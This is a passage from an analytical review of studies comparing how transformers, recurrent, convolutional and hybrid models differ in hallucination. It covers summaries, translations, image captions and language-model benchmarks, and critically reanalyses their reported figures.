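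Their evidence that attention itself causes the transformer's robustness is less convincing. They mapped the patches that received the most attention, which tended to cover the bird's beak, claws and feathers, even for a waterbird on land. But any model that had learned the task well, for whatever reason, could focus on the bird like this. The maps also don't show what a convolutional network of equal accuracy would rely on.

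They then restricted each patch to attending to patches within a set distance. Worst-group accuracy fell as the limit tightened, and at the tightest setting the model misclassified every test image in the smallest group. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that global attention is crucial to robustness, but they applied the restriction only at test time, to a model trained with unrestricted attention. Disabling something a trained model depends on usually damages it, and the damage is likely to appear first in the smallest group. A fairer test would pretrain and fine-tune two transformers on the same images, one with local attention and one with global attention, then compare their worst-group accuracy.

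## Human and automatic judgements of translation, summaries and captions

A program can score a challenge set because each item has a known answer, but a summary or translation can be right in many ways, and finding a hallucination in one means comparing it with its source. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups compared the output of recurrent, convolutional and transformer systems with the source, some using human judges and others automatic tests. These systems are obsolete, and none was a general chatbot.

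### One-sentence news summaries

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check summaries of 500 BBC articles. The articles come from XSum, a dataset of about 227,000 articles, each paired with the introductory sentence its journalist wrote. A model learns to write that sentence from the rest of the article. Three trained annotators judged each of 2,500 sentences, which came from four systems and the journalists themselves. They marked every passage that the article didn't support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic.

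One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. The recurrent system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected. The name "Nigel" isn't in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination. A transformer trained from scratch called Khan a former mayor, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines things the article mentions into a claim that isn't in the article. A transformer that started from BERT's pretrained weights correctly wrote that Zac Goldsmith would contest the election.

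The table gives the share of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked. The last column adds the faithful summaries to the unfaithful ones that all three judged to be true.

| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent system | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional system | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
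| Transformer from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not judged |

The transformer trained from scratch did four points worse than the recurrent system, but this gap is weak evidence about the effect of attention. The recurrent system is a pointer-generator, which also uses attention to read the article and can copy words directly from it. Copying may well explain why it had the lowest extrinsic rate. The two systems also split text into tokens differently and used different settings for beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate sentences and picks the most probable. The convolutional system differs from both because it receives information about the article's topics.

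The four-point gap is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about five points either way if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent samples. Researchers would need roughly 1,700 articles to have an 80% chance of detecting a true four-point difference. In their own tests, Maynez and colleagues found no significant difference between these two systems in intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination or truth.

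The ranking even depends on whether one counts passages or words. Annotators marked 1,424 extrinsic passages in the recurrent system's summaries, averaging 8.5 words each, and 1,556 in those of the transformer trained from scratch, averaging 7.4. By total words, the transformer does slightly better, with about 11,500 extrinsic words against 12,100.

The comparison between the two transformers is cleaner because they have the same number of layers and the same width. It mostly isolates the effect of pretraining, although the model that started from BERT's weights also shared them between its encoder and decoder. That model's overall hallucination rate was 6.2 points lower, and its share of faithful or true summaries was 9.4 points higher.

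The journalists' figure of 76.9% suggests that the training data is a cause of hallucination. An introductory sentence often contains a first name, a year or a job title that the rest of the article never repeats. A model trained to imitate such sentences learns to add these kinds of details whether or not it has any basis for them, and would do so with any token mixer. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but only about 6% of the systems' summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were confirmed as true by all three annotators.

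Imitation explains the intrinsic errors less well, since all four systems made them more than twice as often as the journalists did. The differences among the systems were small and not significant, so neither self-attention nor pretraining reduced these errors much.

The transformer's summaries were better written, though no more faithful. Annotators found repetition in 17.5% of the recurrent system's summaries and incoherence in 20.3%. For the transformer trained from scratch, the figures were 8.9% and 11.5%. Readers would probably have found the transformer's summaries more convincing.

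Maynez and colleagues left out a fifth system, a fine-tuned GPT model, because it scored poorly on automatic measures of similarity to the journalists' sentences. The omission is unfortunate because they found that those measures correlate only weakly with faithfulness (at most 0.20), and because the GPT model was the closest in design to today's chatbots.

### The same systems on easier data

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) collected human ratings on XSum and CNN/DailyMail. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail are highlights that stay closer to the article's wording than XSum's do. Crowd workers first discarded sentences that made no sense. Other workers then rated 200 of the remaining sentences per system and dataset as faithful or unfaithful. A system's score is the average share of raters who chose "faithful".

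| System | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent pointer-generator | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Recurrent, selects sentences first | 68.3% | Not tested |
| Recurrent, selects words first | 64.2% | Not tested |
| Convolutional | Not tested | 39.0% |
| Transformer with a BERT-based encoder | 95.0% | 60.5% |

The pointer-generator lost 30 points when it was trained and tested on XSum. This drop is larger than the BERT-based system's lead over it on either dataset. The comparison includes no transformer trained from scratch, so the lead could come from self-attention, from pretraining, or from an extra round of training in which the BERT-based encoder learned to select sentences.

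On CNN/DailyMail, the BERT-based system's lead over the pointer-generator is also partly due to the sampling. Durmus and colleagues wanted to study rephrased sentences, so they excluded any sentence that exactly copied a source sentence or an unbroken part of one. That removed about 70% of the pointer-generator's output and 14% of the BERT-based system's. If all the excluded sentences were faithful, and the rated ones were typical of the rest, about 91% of the pointer-generator's sentences and 96% of the BERT-based system's would be faithful, and the gap would shrink from 25 points to five.

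On XSum, a BERT-based system beat the pointer-generator by 20 points in the ratings of Durmus and colleagues, but by only 2.2 points in the share of summaries that Maynez and colleagues found faithful. The two studies used different BERT-based systems and also defined faithfulness differently. Durmus and colleagues averaged verdicts on whole sentences after removing nonsensical ones, while Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful if it contained even one word that all three annotators had marked.

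Automatic measures couldn't yet settle such disagreements. FEQA turns a summary into questions, has a second model answer them from the article, and counts mismatched answers as signs of unfaithfulness. Durmus and colleagues report that, of the metrics they tried, only FEQA correlated with human ratings on XSum. Maynez and colleagues tried a similar method on the same dataset and got a correlation of 0.04, while a classifier trained on natural language inference reached 0.43.

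### Translations that lose the source

A summary that gets a name wrong usually still stays on its article's subject, but translation systems sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) devised a way to provoke such output and found that many common variants of the translation systems of the time were susceptible.

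Their test first translates a sentence and keeps it only if the translation scores above 0.09 against the reference, using a version of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs. It then inserts one extra token into the source, such as a common word or a punctuation mark, and translates again. The second translation counts as a hallucination if it scores 0.01 or less against the first, which means the two have almost no words in common.

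The rates come from *Hallucination*, a blog post summarising the study. The main recurrent system, an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention between them, hallucinated on 73% of German sentences when it chose the most likely word at each step, and on 48% with beam search. A tiny two-layer transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. The post gives no rate for a convolutional system.

This is a large gap in the transformer's favour, and better translation in general can't explain it, because the transformer's BLEU score was slightly lower. The result fits the evidence from bit strings that transformers learn functions of low sensitivity. Still, both systems attend to the source sentence, and they differ in size and in many other ways. Beam search alone changed the recurrent system's rate by 25 points.

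The percentages also measure how easily someone can provoke a hallucination, not how often one occurs in normal use. If the test tries 300 tokens in each of four positions, it makes 1,200 attempts per sentence. If each attempt independently had a one in a thousand chance of causing a hallucination, the test would provoke at least one in 70% of sentences.

More varied training data helped, as it did with HANS and the flip-flop strings. Agarwal and colleagues report that augmenting the training data with a perturbed copy of every sentence significantly reduced hallucination. According to *Hallucination*, the protection was greatest against perturbations with the kinds of token and the positions that the model had trained on.

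### Memorised sentences and wrong translations

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) used only transformers in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, so their experiments can't compare architectures. The experiments do show how much the hallucination rate can vary within a single architecture.

They first asked which sentences are vulnerable to an inserted word. From a collection of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs they drew ten random subsets and trained a model on each. They then estimated how far the models had memorised each pair:

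memorisation = average quality if the pair was in training − average quality if it wasn't

One training pair, with "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect translation. Models trained on this pair translated the phrase almost perfectly, while the others got almost nothing right.

Raunak and colleagues added each of 30 common words to the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 others chosen at random. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in only one of the others. The difference was much smaller, 8 against 4, when they gave credit only for exact matches with the reference. The memorised sentences also contained many sums and repeated words, which might have made them fragile too. Attention was more concentrated on the memorised sentences than on the random ones,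 the opposite of what we would expect if diluted attention caused hallucinations.

In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the new total. They arranged the wrong pairs in four ways, trained a model on each version, and had every model translate the same 21 German sentences.

| Wrong pairs in the training data | BLEU on the ordinary test | Output for the 21 sentences |
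|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 33.75 | 33% hallucinated |
| 21,000 sources sharing 21 unrelated translations | 33.26 | 43% hallucinated, nearly all exact copies of a training translation |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 34.03 | 76% repeated phrases in a loop |
| 21 sources, each with one unrelated translation, repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | All gave the wrong translation from training |

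The models in the last two rows had trained on the 21 test sentences with wrong translations, so their results are unsurprising. The models in the second and third rows had never seen those sentences. One test sentence is about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future, but the model trained on 21 shared translations wrote that a football player had never experienced such a victory. BLEU scores on the ordinary test barely changed, so a developer who monitored only those scores would have missed the problem.

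The 43% rate is nine hallucinations in 21 test sentences, and the same pattern caused only two when the models translated from English into German, so the exact rates mean little. But wrong pairs did produce hallucinations in a model that otherwise had none, and the type of wrong pair strongly affected the type of hallucination.

Training one model on another's translations, a technique called knowledge distillation, can increase hallucinations. An automatic detector flagged 41 suspect translations in the original 160,000 pairs. The detector flagged 120 after a model trained on the clean data retranslated the German sentences, and 688 after the model trained on 21 shared translations did the same. A transformer trained on such data may learn hallucinations that its own design did not cause.

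### Objects that aren't in the picture

Image captioning allows a more direct test of attention. For Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, a hallucination is an object in the caption that isn't in the picture. Their metric, CHAIR, has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

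One system described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but the picture contained no bench. The caption mentions three objects, one of which is not in the picture, so its CHAIRᵢ is 0.33 and its CHAIRₛ is 1. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, scored this caption higher than a correct one that mentioned only the woman and the phone.

CHAIR uses the dataset's object labels and captions written by people to determine what a picture contains. It covers 80 kinds of object and does not measure errors in colour, number or action. Researchers still use it, for example in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026).

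All the captioners in the 2018 study use LSTMs, not transformers, to generate captions. In those with attention, the LSTM weights different regions of the image as it generates the caption. In the main comparison, with the standard training loss, the four systems with attention hallucinated in 7.4% to 10.8% of captions. Three systems without it did so in 10.7% to 17.7%, and the best of those had a stronger image network.

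To find out how much of this was due to attention, Rohrbach and colleagues took one captioner apart.

| Version of the captioner | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% |
| Plain average over image regions instead of attention | 14.2% |
| No separate features for each region | 25.7% |

Replacing attention with an average added 3.4 points, and removing the regional features added another 11.5. Rohrbach and colleagues conclude that attention-based captioners owe much of their advantage to their access to these features. The numbers support this conclusion, though "access" needs qualifying. The plain-average version, like the version without regional features, does not preserve which region is which. Its advantage is that it can learn to transform each region's features before averaging them.

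The effect of attention itself is small enough that it should be interpreted with caution. The complete captioner's rate is 10.8% here but 8.4% in the main comparison, and a simple captioner without attention has rates of 23.6% and 15.4% respectively. Something other than the named components, presumably the training settings, evidently matters as much as attention.

The training objective also affects hallucination. Training the same captioner to maximise its CIDEr score raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with hallucinations from 8.4% to 13.6%. This result resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about benchmarks that reward guessing, but it comes from a training experiment.

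Many of the false objects came from spurious patterns. Captioners tended to add a table after the word "sitting", and a laptop when the picture showed a cat. The systems that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the guesses of a language model that never saw the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore tested captioners on pictures whose captions paired objects that never occurred together in training. Hallucinations rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for the captioner with the lower rate of the two described above, and from 15.4% to 21.3% for the simple one without attention. The rate stayed lower with attention but rose by more than a third in both cases, so attention gave little protection against the new object pairs.

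Only the captioning study removed attention while keeping the rest of the system, and that was attention to an image. The recurrent summariser and translator already had attention, so comparing them with transformers can at most show the effect of replacing recurrence with self-attention. The results disagree, since the transformer had a large advantage in translation under perturbation but none in the news summaries.

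## Language models that differ mainly in architecture

Removing attention from a small captioner and retraining it takes little compute. Doing the same with a large language model takes as much compute as training a new one, so most comparisons use existing models. Two studies have compared such models by measuring hallucination directly. One found that recurrent models follow the text they are given more closely than transformers do, and the other found the opposite. But where both studies tested the same matched models, their results mostly agree. The disagreement comes largely from models that differ in training as well as architecture.

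### Twenty tests and no overall winner

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers, recurrent models and hybrids with up to 70 billion parameters on 20 tasks. Some tasks measured factual errors, for example by asking trivia questions without supporting text. Others measured faithfulness errors, for example by asking for a summary of an article or an answer based on a passage. Neither transformers nor the other models hallucinated more overall, but the larger models' results differed by architecture on two tasks.

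PopQA tests free recall of long-tail facts, and Huang and colleagues counted an answer only if it exactly matched the expected one. MemoTrap asks a model to complete a well-known proverb with an unusual ending. For example, the model might be told to end "Better late than never" with "early" instead. If it writes "never", it has reproduced the memorized proverb rather than followed the instruction.

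| Model | Architecture | PopQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Transformer | 17.5% | 38.9% |
| FalconMamba 7B | Recurrent | 0.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Transformer | 21.3% | 34.4% |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | Hybrid | 16.0% | 42.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Transformer | 31.9% | 36.1% |
| Jamba | Hybrid | 0.4% | 69.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Mamba 2.8B | Recurrent | 11.9% | 47.3% |

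Huang and colleagues suggest that a transformer works like a retrieval system over memorised text, while a recurrent model memorises less and relies more on its context. This would explain why the recurrent and hybrid models in the first three pairs recalled fewer rare facts but were better at altering proverbs.

The fourth pair, Pythia and Mamba, is the only closely matched one in the table, and its results are reversed. Both models come in five roughly matched sizes, all trained on the same text. Pythia scored 1 to 9 points higher on MemoTrap at every size, while Mamba scored higher on PopQA at four sizes and tied at the fifth.

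Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these families don't show the pattern. They suggest that it appears only with more training, since Pythia and Mamba learned from 300 billion tokens and the others from over a trillion. As evidence, they say that the models with less training improve on MemoTrap as they get larger, when larger models should normally do worse. But in their own results, Pythia's score falls from 72.4% at 160 million parameters to 42.4% at 12 billion, and Mamba's falls from 71.6% to 47.3% between its smallest and largest versions. More training may still matter, but this evidence doesn't support that explanation.

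### Rare facts and the form of the answer

FalconMamba's 0.7% on PopQA is hard to reconcile with its other scores. On TriviaQA, it answered 64.1% correctly after eight worked examples, compared with 58.7% for Falcon. Its average over all the free-recall tests was 39.9%, compared with Falcon's 33.0%.

That average includes three scores from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and FalconMamba led by between 15 and 24 points on each. Without them, FalconMamba averages 35.8% and Falcon averages 36.5%, so FalconMamba's overall lead is not evidence that it recalls more facts. But it scored higher on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, so it should be able to answer more than one in a hundred questions about rare facts.

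The form of the answers is a more likely explanation. Exact matching rejects a correct answer if the model puts it in a full sentence. Huang and colleagues gave the models 8 or 64 worked examples, which show the expected form, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but they list none for PopQA. Finch 3B, another recurrent model, scored 45.6% on TriviaQA and zero on PopQA, where even a model with a poor memory for rare facts should get a few answers right.

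Transformers show the same symptom after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. The tuned version of LLaMA2 70B scored 13.0% on PopQA, down from 31.9%, while its TriviaQA score fell only from 80.1% to 73.8%. Its PopQA score was below even the 13.6% of the much smaller, untuned Gemma 2B, which suggests that PopQA doesn't measure knowledge of rare facts alone.

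*Olmo Hybrid* shows that a test's format can change which model scores higher. When models had to write out answers to Natural Questions, the hybrid Kimi Linear scored 25.9% and the transformer Olmo 3 scored 32.5%. On a multiple-choice version, Kimi Linear scored 78.1% and Olmo 3 scored 69.5%.

RecurrentGemma's lower PopQA scores more plausibly reflect a loss of knowledge, because they are well above zero. At 2 billion parameters, it scored 7.6%, against 13.6% for Gemma. But at the larger size, the order reversed after instruction tuning, with RecurrentGemma 9B scoring 18.8%, Gemma 2 9B 16.8% and Gemma 7B 12.0%. This reversal is evidence against an inherent weakness in recurrent layers, which instruction tuning should not easily remove.

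The closest comparison of a transformer with a hybrid also shows no such weakness. After instruction tuning on the same data, Olmo 3 scored 16.5% on PopQA and Olmo Hybrid 16.8%. After further training on preferred answers, they scored 20.7% and 21.0%. Olmo Hybrid keeps some attention, so these results don't show whether purely recurrent models have the weakness. But Huang and colleagues' claim also covers hybrids, and Jamba's 0.4% is among their most striking evidence for it.

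### Altered proverbs as a test of faithfulness

MemoTrap has a different weakness, because a model can score well either by attending closely to the instruction or by never having learned the proverb. Pythia 160M had the highest score of all the untuned models, 72.4%, but answered only 0.3% of the TriviaQA questions. It is unlikely to attend to the instruction more closely than LLaMA3 70B, which scored 33.0%.

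FalconMamba does know a good deal, so ignorance is a less likely reason for its 58.8%. Its training data may be the reason instead. Before any instruction tuning, FalconMamba already resembles a tuned transformer:

| Model | MemoTrap | TruthfulQA, one correct option | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba 7B | 58.8% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 38.9% | 22.4% | 12.2% |
| Falcon 7B, tuned | 60.8% | 29.0% | 15.5% |
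| LLaMA3 8B | 33.8% | 27.1% | 10.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B, tuned | 59.2% | 36.0% | 38.5% |

IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions about things like format. Instruction tuning raised all three scores for both transformers and cut Falcon's PopQA score from 17.5% to 8.7%. So the differences that Huang and colleagues attribute to recurrence match the direction of the effects of tuning. If FalconMamba's pretraining included many examples of instructions, this could explain its high MemoTrap score and part of its low PopQA score. The study doesn't test this explanation and can't rule it out, because Falcon and FalconMamba were trained differently.

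After both models were tuned, Falcon led on MemoTrap, 60.8% to 56.2%. RecurrentGemma 9B's lead over Gemma 2 9B shrank from 8 points to less than one. Only Jamba kept a large lead, scoring 74.5% to Mixtral's 42.3%.

### Size and instruction tuning

Larger models made fewer factual errors in every family that Huang and colleagues tested. For faithfulness they report a difference between architectures. Transformers improved with size, while recurrent and hybrid models levelled off early. To compare families, they divided the gain in score by the relative increase in size:

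gain for scale = (score of larger model − score of base model) / (size ratio − 1)

If a model ten times as large scores 9 points higher, the result is 9/9 = 1. Faithfulness values were close to zero for the recurrent and hybrid families and higher for the transformers.

Huang and colleagues conclude that recurrent layers give a model an inherent ability to follow its context that making the model larger can't improve much. For example, they say the smallest Mamba is about as faithful as LLaMA2 7B, but this is true only of the average. Mamba 130M scored 71.6% on MemoTrap, but on SQuADv2, which asks questions about short passages, it scored 1.4% against LLaMA2's 29.0%. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, it scored 27.2%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Larger versions of Mamba score much higher on the reading tests but lower on MemoTrap. These trends partly cancel out,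 so a flat average doesn't mean that faithfulness has stopped changing.

Among the transformers, instruction tuning raised the faithfulness average by 10.1 points for LLaMA3 8B and by 13.0 for Gemma 2 27B, but lowered it by 0.7 for Falcon. The average changed by less than 0.3 points for FalconMamba and both sizes of RecurrentGemma, and it fell by 6.9 for Jamba.

Only four recurrent or hybrid models support this contrast, and each developer tuned its models on different data. The Jamba comparison is particularly doubtful because the tuned model, Jamba 1.5 Mini, is a later release than the untuned one. It scored 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, while the untuned Jamba scored 17.4%. Such a low score from a tuned model suggests a fault in the test set-up more than a property of recurrent layers.

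### Replacing attention layers in one model

Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they replaced a quarter or half of LLaMA3 8B's attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers on general text. New layers might do worse simply because they are new, so the researchers made control versions by resetting the same share of attention layers and training those instead. They then tuned all four models on the same instructions.

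| Version of LLaMA3 8B | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, tuned | Factuality | Factuality, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| 25% of attention layers reset | 31.4 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 30.3 | 34.8 | 39.0 | 40.6 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | 39.1 | 39.6 |

(The original's tuning used other data, so its tuned scores aren't comparable with the rest.)

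Before tuning, the factuality scores of the Mamba and reset versions differ by at most 0.3 points, and both are well below the original's. The disruption therefore made the models lose facts, but the choice of new layer made almost no difference. If recurrent layers were bad at storing rare facts, the Mamba versions should have fallen further than the reset versions. In the closed-book tests, the Mamba version with half its layers replaced scored 2 points higher than the matching control.

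On faithfulness, the Mamba versions led by about 4 points before tuning. Their largest lead was in following instructions, where replacing a quarter of the layers gave 20.8 and resetting them gave 14.3. After tuning, the difference in faithfulness was less than half a point at both levels. Huang and colleagues correctly emphasise that only the reset versions gained from tuning, but the gain was just enough to match the Mamba versions.

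None of the four altered models came close to matching the original, so the new layers had probably not finished learning. The experiment may therefore show that Mamba layers recover faster when inserted into an already trained transformer, which would be weak evidence about models trained from the start with either mixer.

### Planted falsehoods at matched data

Sadi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing five pairs of Pythia and Mamba models, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their paper is a preprint, but its comparison is better controlled than the one Huang and colleagues published in a conference collection in 2025.

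To test free recall, Sadi and colleagues asked the two largest models 200 short factual questions from SimpleQA. Two annotators classified the answers without knowing which model had written them. Each model got 3 right. Sadi and colleagues conclude that removing attention doesn't change failures of recall, though they note that scores this close to zero could hide a smaller effect.

Their other results suggest that recall did differ. Before the context test described below, they asked every model about 111 better-known facts without giving it any text. Mamba recalled more of them in all five pairs. The gap was largest between Pythia 1B, which recalled 27, and Mamba 790M, which recalled 97. Pythia 410M recalled 41, more than the larger Pythia 1B, so the prompt may have worked poorly for some models. These results agree with the PopQA and TriviaQA scores in Huang and colleagues, where Mamba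 2.8B also beat Pythia 2.8B. They give no reason to think that attention improves free recall, but they don't show that attention harms it either, because the models also differ in training settings and other parts.

The main test used texts that each contained one false statement about one of 111 facts. More than half of the facts were national capitals, and the rest were currencies, chemical symbols, authors, painters and planets. Each text had 9 or 31 lines of simple statements such as "Cows produce milk", with the false line at the start, in the middle or at the end. This made six texts per fact, or 666 in all. The model was prompted to answer using only the text.

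| Pair | Facts known without a text, of 111 | Falsehood repeated, of 666 | Repeated in long texts when both models knew the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M / Mamba 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 | 92% / 32% |
| Pythia 1B / Mamba 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 | 94% / 51% |
| Pythia 1.4B / Mamba 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 | 97% / 26% |
| Pythia 2.8B / Mamba 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 | 95% / 75% |

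Sadi and colleagues don't interpret the smallest pair, because both models often failed to read the text at all. In the other four pairs, Pythia repeated nearly every falsehood and Mamba repeated fewer. Four more transformers, from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, repeated at least 98.8% of the falsehoods in the long texts. When Mamba didn't repeat a falsehood, it mostly gave the true answer.

Mamba's greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference. The last column covers only facts that both models knew, and the gap remains in every pair.

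A second control tested whether Mamba could read the planted line. Sadi and colleagues planted true statements and looked at facts that a model could get only from the text. In long texts, Mamba 790M answered 14 of 14 correctly and Mamba 2.8B answered 7 of 8. Results were weaker for the other two sizes. Mamba 1.4B, which had by far the largest gap, answered 4 of 6, and Mamba 370M answered 43 of 57, compared with 68 of 70 for Pythia 410M. Mamba 370M also gave neither the planted nor the true answer in 29% of the long conflict texts, so part of its gap probably comes from poor reading.

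The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹³⁹, exaggerate the certainty because their calculation assumes that the six texts about each fact are independent. A model that doesn't repeat a falsehood from one text will tend not to repeat it from the others. Each size also had only one training run, and the Mamba models differ widely. Mamba 1.4B repeated 28% of the falsehoods and Mamba 2.8B repeated 85%, while the gap between the two 2.8B models is 13 percentage points. The direction is the same in four pairs, which is good evidence that Mamba defers less to the text, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

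Sadi and colleagues count repeating a falsehood as an error, but with this prompt it is also the faithful response. Pythia was therefore more faithful to the prompt, and Mamba more often disobeyed it by giving a true answer.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is therefore real. Huang and colleagues found recurrent models more faithful to their context, and Sadi and colleagues found them less so.

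Both studies tested Pythia and Mamba, though, and their results for those models agree in direction. Pythia followed the prompt more often in four of Sadi and colleagues' pairs and had a higher MemoTrap score in all five of Huang and colleagues' pairs. Only the results for the newer, unmatched models contradict this.

Even among the newer models, the result depends on the task. Huang and colleagues also ran NQ-Swap, in which a passage contains a substituted answer that conflicts with the real one. This is much closer than MemoTrap to Sadi and colleagues' test. They give no separate scores for it, but they do give the average of three reading tests and the scores on the other two. That implies about 24% for Falcon and 4% for FalconMamba, and about 46% for Mixtral and 30% for Jamba. RecurrentGemma 9B and Gemma 2 9B both come out at roughly 40%. (The same calculation gives an impossible negative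 score for Pythia 160M, so at least one published number is wrong.)

On NQ-Swap, FalconMamba and Jamba, which had the most impressive MemoTrap results, followed a conflicting passage less often than the transformers they were paired with. This contradicts the claim that recurrent models rely more on context, which is based mainly on MemoTrap. A MemoTrap prompt is a single short instruction, so the model doesn't have to search for anything. It only has to follow the instruction instead of completing a familiar phrase.

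Text length accounts for part of the difference. Mamba 2.8B repeated 93.7% of the falsehoods in 9-line texts and 76.3% in 31-line texts, while Pythia's rate fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. In a pilot with more familiar facts and 9-line texts, both models followed the text every time. With a prompt as short as MemoTrap's, the gap between them might almost disappear. But length can't explain the whole difference, because Mamba 1.4B repeated only 26.4% of the falsehoods even in the short texts.

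Model size alone explains little. RecurrentGemma 2B is smaller than the largest Mamba in Sadi and colleagues' study, yet it scored 54.7% on MemoTrap, compared with 47.7% for Gemma 2B. The amount and kind of training data could matter more, but no one has yet run both tests on large models with the same training.

The remaining explanation is that recurrent models are worse at recalling information from a text. Sadi and colleagues suggest that Mamba weighs the text against what it learned in training. A simpler possibility is that Mamba retrieves the planted line less reliably, so it gives a strongly memorised answer more often. The study's control for reading can't distinguish the two because it used facts the model hadn't memorised, so even weak retrieval of the line could produce the right answer.

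Several results are consistent with weak retrieval. Mamba's deference fell as the texts grew longer. Across the four pairs, it averaged 59.5% when the falsehood was at the start, 47.3% in the middle and 63.7% at the end. Deliberate weighing of sources would not easily explain the drop in the middle, since a line's position is little reason to distrust it. Deference also varied by type of fact. It was lowest for authors (35%) and chemical symbols (37%), where the true answer is closely tied to its subject, as with gold and Au, and was 67% for capitals and planets.

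### Recall from context in larger models

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) made a better-controlled comparison at a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a model using Mamba-2, a faster revision of Mamba, each with about 8 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens, with the same tokenizer and training settings.

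The transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 had almost equal averages on five tests of common sense and simple science, at 67.9%, 68.1% and 68.6% respectively. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the transformer scored 46.3% when given five worked examples. Mamba scored 28.0% and Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not much better than guessing.

The standard version of MMLU tests more than knowledge. It lists the options in the prompt and asks for a letter, so a model must also match its preferred answer to the right letter. Waleffe and colleagues attribute the gap to Mamba-2's weaker ability to copy and learn from the prompt. Further training nearly closed the gap, with Mamba-2 at 48.7% and the transformer at 50.1% after 3.5 trillion tokens. Without worked examples, Mamba-2 was slightly ahead. Stopping the evaluation at 1.1 trillion tokens would have made a skill that Mamba-2 learns slowly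 look like one it can't learn.

The recurrent models still had difficulty looking up a number in a phone book placed in the prompt, however long they trained. A fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy, and this limit matters most on tasks of this kind.

Waleffe and colleagues solved this problem by adding a few attention layers. Their hybrid has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. Trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. The tests include Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, which check for factual errors, and SQuADv2, which tests reading. A version extended to long texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. It had more trouble with three tests that require combining several documents, so a few attention layers may not be enough for every use of a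 long context.

*Olmo Hybrid* provides a newer comparison, from 2026. The transformer Olmo 3 has full attention in a quarter of its layers, and in the rest each token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid keeps the full-attention layers and replaces the others with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that stores associations in a matrix S. For each token the layer computes a key k of length 1 and a value v, and updates the matrix:

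Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. If β is 1/2, the term in brackets erases whatever the matrix held under the key k before the layer adds the new value. Values under unrelated keys (at right angles to k) are only multiplied by α. The layer can therefore replace one stored association and keep the others.

*Olmo Hybrid* also reports results for FalconMamba, which has no attention. All three models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, though FalconMamba's training data was different.

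| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid | FalconMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, from memory | 32.5 | 34.8 | 35.1 |
| Jeopardy, from memory | 60.3 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| SQuAD, from a passage | 93.6 | 92.1 | 75.9 |
| CoQA, from a passage | 72.8 | 67.4 | 59.7 |
| DROP, from a passage | 71.5 | 72.9 | 41.6 |
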